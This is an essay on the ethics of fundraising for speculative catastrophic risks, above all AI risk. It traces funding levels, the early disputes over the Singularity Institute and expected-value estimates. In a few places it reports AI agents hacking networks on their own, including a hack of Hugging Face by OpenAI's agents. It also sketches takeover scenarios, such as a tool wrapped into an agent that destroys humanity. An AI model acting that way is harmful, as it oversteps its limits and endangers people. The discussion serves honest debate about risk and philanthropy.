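# The ethics of asking for donations to reduce speculative catastrophic risks

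## What are donors asked to pay for when the catastrophe is uncertain?

Some charities raise money to prevent disasters that have never happened, such as a laboratory-made plague that kills most of humanity or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Their staff have no past cases to count, so they argue from models, analogies and expert judgement, much of which other experts dispute. People have argued over these appeals for donations since at least 2009, when the money was going to the Singularity Institute, a small AI risk charity. They disagree about whether the appeals come too early, what the people making them owe their audience, and how an outsider should judge them.

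An appeal for malaria nets has fewer of these problems. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, says in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes. It invites readers to help pay for insecticide-treated bed nets, among other things. Researchers have tested such nets in randomised trials, and a sceptical donor can look up the results. In these trials, some villages received nets while others went without during the study, and the researchers counted the children who died in each group.

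In *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, recommends funding technical research to make AI systems behave as people want and expect. It bases this recommendation on the possibility that an unsafe system might permanently limit humanity's potential or even end civilisation, not on evidence from a trial. It directs donors to the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

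### What the research donor cannot check

The most obvious uncertainty is the size of the risk. Malaria kills people every year, and health agencies estimate how many. A speculative risk is a possible harm whose probability can't be estimated from past cases, so the estimate has to come from models or judgement. An engineered pandemic worse than any natural one is an example. Part of a risk can stop being speculative while the rest remains so. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the risks of advanced AI as "no longer hypothetical" and cites an AI model that can break into computer networks on its own. Harm of that kind has now occurred. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But any estimate of the chance that such attacks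 lead to a global catastrophe still has to come from models or judgement.

The severity of the catastrophe also matters. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, such as a nuclear war that destroys harvests on several continents. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, such as a pathogen that leaves no survivors. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Giving What We Can acknowledges that its case is strongest for people who care about future generations, and that donors who care less about them have a reason to give elsewhere.

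Advocates who ask for money despite a low chance of success usually reason in terms of expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10 lives. But the 1 in 100 has to be estimated, and more accurate inputs may not make the estimate reliable, because there is also model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model's structure is right. Suppose an analyst multiplies the chance that a company builds a dangerous AI system by the chance that the system escapes control. Both figures could be accurate and the result still badly wrong if the real danger came from many weaker systems acting together, which the calculation leaves out.

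It is also uncertain whether the work helps. Giving What We Can concedes that nobody can test whether a project prevented an existential catastrophe, and that donors must rely heavily on theory. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) explains why waiting won't solve this problem. Extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to learn from it, and if it doesn't happen, nobody can tell which grant deserves the credit. Environmental charities can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but funders of AI risk work use indirect indicators, which they choose based on their prior view of how AI will develop, and that view is itself disputed.

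It can be unclear whether a donation reduces the risk or increases it, a doubt that doesn't arise with bed nets for malaria. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to this field, closed one of its core programmes partly because its staff worried that the programme had helped to speed up AI. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute over a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, made to OpenAI. Critics say the grant accelerated the technology that the foundation feared. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which neither side can observe.

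Donors also struggle to judge whether an organisation is any good. Campos and Schiff note that early funders backed people in a field with no degree courses, no established credentials and often no formal peer review. Sometimes this worked out. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that trained people for AI safety careers. The first cohort under its present name, MATS, had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. This is decent evidence that MATS can train people and place them in jobs, but much weaker evidence that the risk has fallen. The funder also picked this success from many grants after the results were known.

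In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview tells donors that they need not investigate each organisation's "budgets, track record, and counterfactual likelihood of funding", because its grantmakers will. This is a reasonable division of labour, but donors face the same difficulty in judging the grantmakers, who also cannot count the catastrophes they have prevented.

The "counterfactual likelihood of funding", or the chance that work would be funded anyway, matters to donors to bed nets as well as donors to AI research. A marginal donation is the next sum given, judged by what it adds to what would have happened anyway. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, whose line of work ten other teams are also pursuing, so a grant to her may add little, however good her results. Room for more funding is how much more money an organisation could use well at present.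 A net distributor with trucks and staff for one more district can use only enough money to supply that district. GiveWell measures programmes against a benchmark for cost-effectiveness, while AI research has no agreed benchmark. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the bar that a programme must clear from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, and it estimated that this might allow around $90 million of extra grants.

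### Believing, giving and asking

The research may still be worth funding. But different ways of responding to the risk need different amounts of justification, and people often fail to distinguish between them.

To believe that a risk deserves study, a person need only think that the harm would be large, that the chance is not negligible, and that there is some way to learn more at modest cost. The same person can believe this about asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI without ever paying for research on any of them.

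Giving one's own money takes more, since the same money could have bought nets, but the giver may act on a hunch, or on values that few others share. Berger writes that Coefficient's early AI grants "felt highly speculative at the time". Most of that money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and if the bet had failed they would have lost mostly their own fortune. (Mostly, because tax relief on donations spreads some of the cost to other taxpayers, and because the grantmakers who pick the projects are spending somebody else's money.)

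Asking other people to donate creates duties that donating does not. One reason is that the asker relies on the listener's trust. Every appeal does this, but if a charity exaggerates how many bed nets it has distributed, a survey team can go and count them. A listener who trusts the wrong person about an unprecedented catastrophe may never find out. The less the listener can check, the more care the asker owes in making claims.

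Some of the money donated to reduce these risks would otherwise have been spent on holidays, and some would have gone to other charities. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, warns in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is", so other causes can be neglected. Large foundations make this trade-off explicitly. Berger describes trying to divide Coefficient's budget so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds, which cover global health and farm animals as well as AI. Overstating the case for one fund would take money from the others.

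Fundraisers, researchers and fund managers often draw salaries from the donations they solicit, and Coefficient encourages the AI safety groups it supports to budget for higher pay so that they can compete for talent. The interest can also be indirect. Berger, for example, mentions in a footnote that his wife joined the staff of MATS. Such interests give donors a reason to want more support for a claim than the asker's confidence. They don't make the claim false, and people who distribute mosquito nets draw salaries too.

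However, if the danger is real, someone who sees it and keeps quiet out of scruple leaves everyone else worse informed, and perhaps worse protected. The extra duties are therefore better read as conditions on asking than as a ban. Giving What We Can partly meets these conditions by including, within its own appeal, reasons a reader might have for putting the money elsewhere.

### False, unsupported, dishonest

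Critics of these appeals often say something like "this is nonsense", which can mean at least three things. They may mean that the claim is false, because there is no such danger or the research will not reduce it. They may mean that the speaker has not given adequate reasons for the claim, whether or not it is true. Or they may mean that the speaker presents it dishonestly, by hiding doubts, leaving out what a donor would want to know, or misstating what the money is for.

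Each complaint can be true without the others. A wild guess that AI will cause a disaster within ten years is unsupported even if the disaster happens. A sincere researcher can report good evidence for a conclusion that later proves wrong. A charity that runs a project to spare chickens from suffering can mislead a climate donor about the project's purpose by pitching it as a way to cut emissions, even if every sentence in the pitch is accurate and well sourced.

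Critics need different evidence to show that a claim is false, dishonest or unsupported. To show that it is false, they need facts about the world, which are scarce for a catastrophe with a small yearly probability. Twenty years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against a risk of one in a thousand per year. To show dishonesty, critics need facts about what the speaker knew. But an outsider can often judge now whether a claim has support by reading the reasons given for it. Lack of support is therefore usually the more productive complaint, and critics should settle it before accusing anybody of bad faith.

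To show how neglected these dangers are, Giving What We Can's appeal repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison that the international body upholding the ban on biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant. The figure may well be right, but it describes one treaty body as of 2016. It gives weak support to the idea that biosecurity lacks money a decade later, when a single foundation has committed over $150 million to the field in under a year. The comparison is out of date, but it isn't dishonest, because Giving What We Can prints the 2016 date beside the number.

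### How much money there is, and whose

The sums involved have grown greatly. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, once surveyed the groups working on catastrophic risk in general and found that the two largest, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in just part of 2026.

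The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, is the best overview of other AI safety funders, though its figures are often best guesses from public information. In the table, Coefficient's row uses Coefficient's own figures, and the other rows use the bulletin's.

| Funder | AI safety, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
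| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | major donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | a stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

With the smaller funders included, the bulletin's rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the bulletin puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, above Coefficient's own figure. The order of magnitude still seems right, and one foundation still seems to supply more than half of the total in either year. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient has also promised GiveWell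 $1 billion, so it now supports both of the causes that opened this comparison.

Total funding for catastrophic risk is harder to calculate, but it is at least $416 million for 2025, the amount Coefficient alone put into AI and biosecurity. Most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $34 million into AI and 7% into biological risks, and Coefficient recently approved $160 million for a single new AI alignment organisation. Nuclear weapons, which have already destroyed cities, attract far less from these donors. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, a new consortium of nuclear funders received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and funded 12 projects, for a total of $5.44 million.

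Much larger sums may come from the AI industry itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation, which controls OpenAI, made only about $41 million in grants in 2025. Its giving has since sped up, with $1 billion in commitments over eight months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

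Not all of this money is for catastrophic risk. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits in fields such as the arts, journalism and community services. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that much of the company's safety research will stay in-house and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Charities are already courting many Anthropic employees who cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

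A hundred-dollar donation may still be useful in a field with a billion-dollar funder. Coefficient says that it turns down many proposals, even good ones, and that staff time limits its work. That leaves projects for smaller donors to fund, though they would need some way to tell the good proposals Coefficient had no time for from the ones it reviewed and thought weak.

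## How did donors and critics first argue over paying for AI risk research?

In the 2000s, few organizations took donations for AI risk research. The best known was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had helped found in 2000. Its staff expected that somebody would eventually build an AI far more capable than any human. They thought such a system would probably destroy humanity unless its builders had first worked out how to give it goals compatible with what people want. They called an AI with such goals "Friendly", and they meant to develop the theory behind it and, if they could, build one before anybody built an AI without such goals.

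The Institute was small and a few people supplied most of its money. A reader of Less Wrong, the discussion forum that the Institute had started, examined the Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). (SIAI stands for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.) Until 2005 the Institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants, not a salary. Donations grew from 2006, the year of the first Singularity Summit, the Institute's public conference on future technology. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000: $125,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The reader had expected many small donors and admitted to being wrong.

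A thief took $118,803 from the Institute in 2009. Otherwise the finances looked sound, with a surplus in every year but 2008, though the reserves would not have covered a year's spending. The reader, who had never given to the Institute, decided to start. Tax filings show where money went but not whether the research was any good, and the reader suggested that donors next ask the Institute what it would do immediately with more money.

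### A donor asks for the evidence

In August 2010 a Less Wrong user writing as XiXiDu posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He wrote that he could follow much of the Institute's reasoning but could not tell how far to trust it. Each estimate seemed to him to rest on other estimates, with little outside evidence for any of them, and he called the result "a castle in the air". He asked for the data behind the probabilities and pointed out that people were giving considerable sums although nobody independent had reviewed the arguments. He also wondered why people who knew far more than he did, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, weren't doing everything they could to support the Institute.

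The question about Kurzweil and Minsky turned out to be very important, because a layman often can't check a technical argument but can see whether the people who could check it are worried.

Yudkowsky was preparing for that year's Summit and answered in a hurry, leaving other people to find the links. His main advice was that a donor who doubts the claims should put a probability on them and give wherever the next dollar has the highest expected value. On this view, doubt lowers the expected value of giving to the Institute but isn't a separate reason to hold back. When XiXiDu asked for data, Yudkowsky asked whether he had better data, because "suspending judgment is not a realistic policy". He said XiXiDu hadn't read enough to judge, and referred him to a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could improve itself explosively fast. He also argued that scientists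 had no reason to review the arguments because they would gain no prestige by doing so.

This is decent advice for a donor who can estimate the probability. XiXiDu couldn't, and Yudkowsky gave him no figure, only a way of reaching one that started with a very long reading list. Estimates did exist, including one of eight lives saved per dollar by Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, but XiXiDu wanted to see such numbers justified.

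Some supporters gave more modest reasons. One commenter on XiXiDu's post had covered more than 3% of the Institute's costs that year on an upper-middle-class income. This donor thought the Institute would very likely fail, but had looked at the alternatives and found none that came close. Another commenter answered the question about experts by citing the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100 and took the possible disasters seriously, but he had published nothing about it until the Institute invited him to speak at a Summit. He said the subject carried a stigma. If other experts also held such views without publishing them, their silence meant less than XiXiDu supposed.

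XiXiDu then mentioned that he was a donor and promoted the Institute all over the web. Yudkowsky apologised. He had assumed the post came from someone who wanted an excuse not to help and would find another after any reply, and he said he gave such posts much more consideration when he knew they came from donors. A busy person would understandably want a filter like this, but the questions were the same whoever asked them, and an appeal has to persuade people who haven't given yet.

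Two months later Ben Goertzel made a similar complaint, and nobody could blame it on a lack of reading. He was trying to build general AI himself, had served as the Institute's director of research, and had received some of its funding for his own work. In a post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", he objected that the Institute had never properly argued for its central claim, that anyone who built an advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably wipe out humanity.

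### "Hold" or "sell"

GiveWell's readers had also been asking about the Institute. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), posted that June, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's visiting fellows programme, and others. According to his notes, the Institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more work. They said they had no immediate plans for more funding, although they were thinking about better premises, and that a future project to build a Friendly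 AI could cost several million dollars a year.

So new donors had little to pay for just then. For existing donors, Karnofsky borrowed the language of stock tips to ask whether the Institute was a "hold", meaning that they should keep giving, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give. He accepted many of its most controversial premises but had no reason to think that these particular people could do the job. He suggested that if they had rare insight into AI, they ought to be able to build something useful and harmless along the way, such as translation software. They replied that publishing anything of general use for building AI might hasten the disaster they were trying to prevent. That position is coherent, but an outsider can't distinguish a group that withholds its discoveries for safety from one that hasn't made any. The Institute also said that it was trying to publish in academic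 journals, partly to prove itself.

Some supporters had told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success made the Institute worth funding. He regarded this as Pascal's mugging, a demand that relies on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome. The people from the Institute agreed with him on this point, saying that others might argue this way on their behalf but they did not.

When people on Less Wrong later cited the interview, the Institute's new leaders disowned it. Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director, said that Murray's answers had represented the Institute badly and that it had since published a strategic plan. Louie Helm, who ran its fundraising, said that Murray knew nothing about its funding needs and that calling this an interview with the Institute was a lie. Karnofsky replied that the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, had arranged the meeting, and that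 Vassar and the chief operating officer had both sent corrections to the notes before they were published. Helm acknowledged he hadn't known this. The interview may well have been a poor guide to the Institute's plans by the end of 2011, but donors had good reason to rely on it that spring.

Jaan Tallinn, a new donor, gave some independent support for what Murray had said about money. In a call that May, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up together, he said that the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, but he wanted it to grow by widening its search for safety tools. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the work to looking for a cure for one's own terminal illness or defusing a bomb. He said it might be too early to know which tools would help, but that doing nothing would be worse.

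Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted the comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the obvious way to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may not be much help to the bomb squad, and have other problems they could work on. Tallinn's analogy depends on an assumption they disputed, that the people doing the work understand the danger well enough for an attempt to be better than doing nothing. But neither critic had shown that people would understand the danger in time if everybody waited.

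### Karnofsky's objections to the research

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He posted the essay on Less Wrong that May, after showing Muehlhauser a draft.

Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the Institute's researchers designed an AI they believed to be Friendly, a hundred of the world's most qualified people checked the argument, and the researchers then switched the system on. He gave the example of cryptography, where people have proved a system secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that the Institute was proposing to risk the world on an untested theory.

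Karnofsky thought there was a safer way to build AI. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. A far more advanced program could similarly calculate which action would best achieve some goal and report the calculation to a human. He called such a program a tool, and called a program that would also carry out the action itself an agent. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, so he took this as the default for future AI. The Institute's researchers assumed that future AI would be an agent and, as far as he could find, had hardly argued for the assumption. Yudkowsky had once written that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this too vague to settle the matter. If tools were possible, he argued, the Institute was laying the groundwork for the more dangerous design.

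Karnofsky and Tallinn had already argued about this by email after their call. Tallinn replied that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a trivial program that keeps asking for the best next step and takes it. He imagined one that asks which data to send over the internet to strip the oxygen from the atmosphere. In 2012 Karnofsky considered a related worry, that people racing for power would build agents on purpose. He answered that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop reckless people from launching such systems.

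His remaining objection was that the Institute's story depended on too many specific developments. Its theory would be useful only if AI made a sudden jump to general superiority. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world, and the tools for studying AI, so much that nobody would need a theory from 2012. Programmers might also never have to make an AI Friendly as a separate step, because they already judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they wanted. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

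He concluded from these that the research would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would make extinction more likely. Both of his 90% figures were judgements, and he admitted he had no tight argument for the first. XiXiDu could have asked him for his data too. But he thought the Institute's arguments were too vague to refute, and that it should say which of the possible replies it was prepared to defend. His complaint that the Institute hadn't properly supported its arguments doesn't depend on his numbers.

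### His objections to the organisation

The Institute's approach was unproven, so a donor had to bet largely on its people. Karnofsky listed reasons not to. The Institute's most famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, had not endorsed its specific claims on record, and their talks gave him the impression that they disagreed with those claims. Its plans contained few measurable goals. Its staff seemed to spend much of their time on forum posts, popular books and training in how to reason, although its stated aim was to make AI safe. It had also lost the equivalent of more than a fifth of a year's $541,080 budget to theft, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of the theft.

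He was also bothered by signs that the Institute's people considered themselves unusually rational. He said that writing well about good reasoning didn't show they were good at it, just as an enjoyable essay on basketball doesn't show that its author can play. The belief could also do harm, because a group that thinks itself more rational than its critics can blame every rejection on the critics' failings and never have to improve its arguments. Yudkowsky's first response to XiXiDu seems to be an example.

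As a fallback, some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this, partly on statistical grounds set out elsewhere, and noted again that the Institute's leading figures rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend grants later, and to name the fund after the cause. He expected the incentive this created to advance the Institute's mission more than a donation would, but he did not want to cut off its funding altogether.

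He also said what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply from the Institute, and said that better endorsements or achievements might also persuade him. If the Institute turned out to be an outstanding opportunity, he said, he would probably help raise money for it.

### How the Institute answered

Muehlhauser conceded much of the criticism, telling Karnofsky that the complaints were mostly either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not clearly answered in the Institute's writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described improvements made since he and Helm arrived in September 2011, including a strategic plan and a donor database. He had learned much of this from a beginner's handbook on running nonprofits. He gave Amy Willey, the chief operating officer hired in December 2009, most of the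 credit for an earlier reform, consolidating the bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. When he became director, he phoned the Institute's advisers, and most of them said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that the reforms could not have happened without more money than the Institute used to have. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed and listed several that had cost very little. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it, that the people he hoped would run it hadn't managed to either, and that spare money had let the Institute keep Muehlhauser on before anybody knew he would become director. Both could be right, because the handbook was cheap but the Institute needed money to survive until it found somebody who would read it. This counts only somewhat against Karnofsky's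 advice to withhold money, because the same funds had also paid for the years of bad management. His critique deserves little credit for reforms that began before he published it, although it did lead the Institute to explain them.

Yudkowsky argued that calling a system a tool rather than an agent made less difference than it seemed to. The hard part was getting the mathematics of a very powerful system right, and a "tool" with the wrong mathematics would fail in much the same way as an agent. He did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more useful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He said that if no safer design was available, Karnofsky's worry about launching a Friendly AI amounted to the claim that research could reduce the risk but not eliminate it, which the Institute had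 always believed.

Muehlhauser also said the case did not need a sudden jump in AI, only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that work done in advance could help. A research team would not rely on a single theory, he argued, since part of its job was to find out which research was likely to stay relevant. The Institute had spent its time on forums and conferences because it needed an audience first, and a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. It lacked endorsements, he said, partly because it had never tried very hard to get them. He repeated that the Institute's case did not rest on a tiny chance of a large impact, because it did not think the chance was tiny.

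Karnofsky welcomed the replies but still did not recommend the Institute. An organisation with a narrow task, such as working out how to specify safe goals, can promise particular results that donors can check. The broader mission Muehlhauser described avoided some of the objections but gave donors less to check, so they would need more confidence in the team as a whole. Muehlhauser cited the forum essays and the Summits as achievements, but they did not give Karnofsky that confidence.

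They also disagreed about what to compare the Institute with. Muehlhauser was writing for people who already regarded existential risk as the most important problem, so he only had to show them that the Institute did better than the handful of other groups working on it. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for money. The difference mattered for donors like the Less Wrong user who posted *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden's advice*. This user's last donation had gone to a malaria charity, whose results seemed much clearer than anything the Institute could promise. Showing such a donor that the Institute was the best of the AI risk groups would not have changed where they gave. The wider disagreement continued. In Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *Conversation on existential risk*, Karnofsky still preferred to think about global catastrophic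 risks in general and resisted drawing a sharp line around extinction.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Two years later Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and had come to see AI risk as an outstanding cause for donors. Karnofsky (2016) announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gave the reasons.

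Most importantly, he had misread the experts' silence. In 2012 he assumed that every important topic has a community of qualified people somewhere, and that if those people weren't endorsing the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to state. His best guess was that the counterarguments had to do with tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

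In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before release and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving such systems the right goals was a real problem. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about these questions than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI, the Institute's new name.

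He also had technical reasons for backing away from his position on tools. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Modern methods also made it hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. Companies now sell AI agents to the public, so the 2012 argument that AI would stay a tool by default has not held up well.

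He also softened his demand for measurable results. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* he wrote that he now saw reasonable hope of doing a lot of good without metrics and feedback loops, mainly because he had read about philanthropists who seemed to have done so through careful reasoning. He tried to allow for successes being better remembered than failures, but that is hard to do, and this reason seems weaker than the ones he gave about AI.

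Karnofsky may still have been right about some things in 2012, despite his later reversal. He found that *Superintelligence* made much the same argument as MIRI had, but more clearly and carefully, which supports his earlier complaint that the Institute argued badly. He also said that MIRI had become better run and more focused, which had addressed some of his criticisms. Donors who held back in 2011 may also have been right to do so, since the Institute was then saying that it had no immediate plans for more money.

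Karnofsky concluded that he should give less weight to missing endorsements and investigate strange but important ideas sooner. He still would not bet on an idea he hadn't investigated thoroughly. A foundation can follow this rule because it can pay people to spend a year or two talking to AI researchers. XiXiDu could not have done that, and for a donor like him, the lack of expert endorsements was still some evidence against an idea, though weaker than it seemed.

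Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 but published strong reservations along with the grant. It doubted that MIRI's technical research would do much to reduce the risk, and thought the research had made limited progress so far. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years, partly because a well-regarded machine learning researcher outside MIRI had reviewed one of MIRI's papers very favourably. The review was close to the kind of endorsement Karnofsky had asked for in 2011.

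## How is the value of a donation against catastrophe calculated?

When XiXiDu asked the Singularity Institute for its data, he was asking for the inputs to a fairly short calculation. The result is an expected value per dollar:

expected lives saved per dollar = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × lives at stake ÷ dollars spent

Suppose a plague would kill a billion people, and a $1 million donation lowers the chance of it happening by one in a million. The donation saves 1,000 lives in expectation, at $1,000 each.

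Analysts usually calculate the reduction in risk by multiplying two numbers: the chance of the catastrophe if nobody spends the money, and the share of that chance that the money removes. The first can come from a historical record, a survey of experts or somebody's judgement. The second is usually harder to find. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war in the next century, based on published estimates of 10% to 85%, and five billion deaths if it happens. The post has no figure for how much of this risk money could remove, so it uses one for pandemics, where $25 billion was assumed to remove 1% of the risk. The result is $1,250 per life saved, and it depends on the pandemic figure as much as on the other two.

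Few donors have $25 billion, so Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, treat a small gift as a proportional share of a large programme. On this view, $10,000 buys one hundred-thousandth of what $1 billion buys. They call this argument naive but approximately correct. If anything, they expect a small gift to achieve more than its share, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. That advantage goes to the first donors in a field, and gifts made after the best projects are funded achieve less.

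### Asteroid surveys

Asteroids are the easiest case because past impacts have left a record. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, starts from the estimate that an impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century. For simplicity, the essay assumes that every such impact would kill everybody and that smaller ones would kill nobody. With ten billion people, removing a century's risk saves 10,000 expected lives. Surveys costing roughly $100 million had ruled out an imminent impact of this size, so each expected life saved cost about $10,000. The essay estimates that international aid saves a life for about $1,000.

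The surveys found no such asteroid on its way, so they did not end up saving anyone. The $10,000 figure reflects their expected value before the results were known.

Greaves and MacAskill do a similar calculation for NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, but they also assume that an impact of this size would have only a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that people who saw it coming could cut that risk by only 5%, by deflecting the asteroid or stocking bunkers with food. Together, these two assumptions make the survey 2,000 times less valuable. With eight billion people alive, saving one expected life then costs about $25 million. This is too pessimistic for a donor who cares about living people, because the calculation counts only deaths from extinction, and an impact that didn't cause extinction could still kill billions.

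Further spending on asteroid detection would achieve far less per dollar than the earliest spending did. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the remaining chance of such an impact is 1 in 150 million over the next century, and another that finding the rest of these asteroids could cost up to $1.2 billion. On the same assumptions, saving one expected life now costs about $45 billion. A charity that quoted the $10,000 figure to raise money for the next survey would be advertising a price that no longer applies.

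### Eight lives per dollar

In the closing talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon estimated that $100 of funding would save 800 lives, and that half a day of somebody's time would save about as many. A sceptical live report in The New Atlantis (2009) recorded two of her inputs, a 7% risk from AI and about seven billion lives affected, which multiply to 490 million expected deaths.

The estimate of eight lives saved per dollar, based on 490 million deaths, is correct only if each dollar removes about one sixty-millionth of the danger. At that rate, $61 million would remove all of it. Funders spent roughly nine times that much on AI safety in 2025 alone, and they don't claim to have eliminated the danger. The rate could hold, at best, for the first donations to a field with almost no funding.

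Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimates, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she said that she had discussed it with many people and that the bargain seemed robust. She thought the figure might fall by a factor of ten if AI developed more gradually than she expected.

When the Singularity Institute (2011) posted an appeal for matched donations on Less Wrong, readers commented on the number. One said he would be spending his money there if the claim was true. Another thought that any back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a high result was probably wrong.

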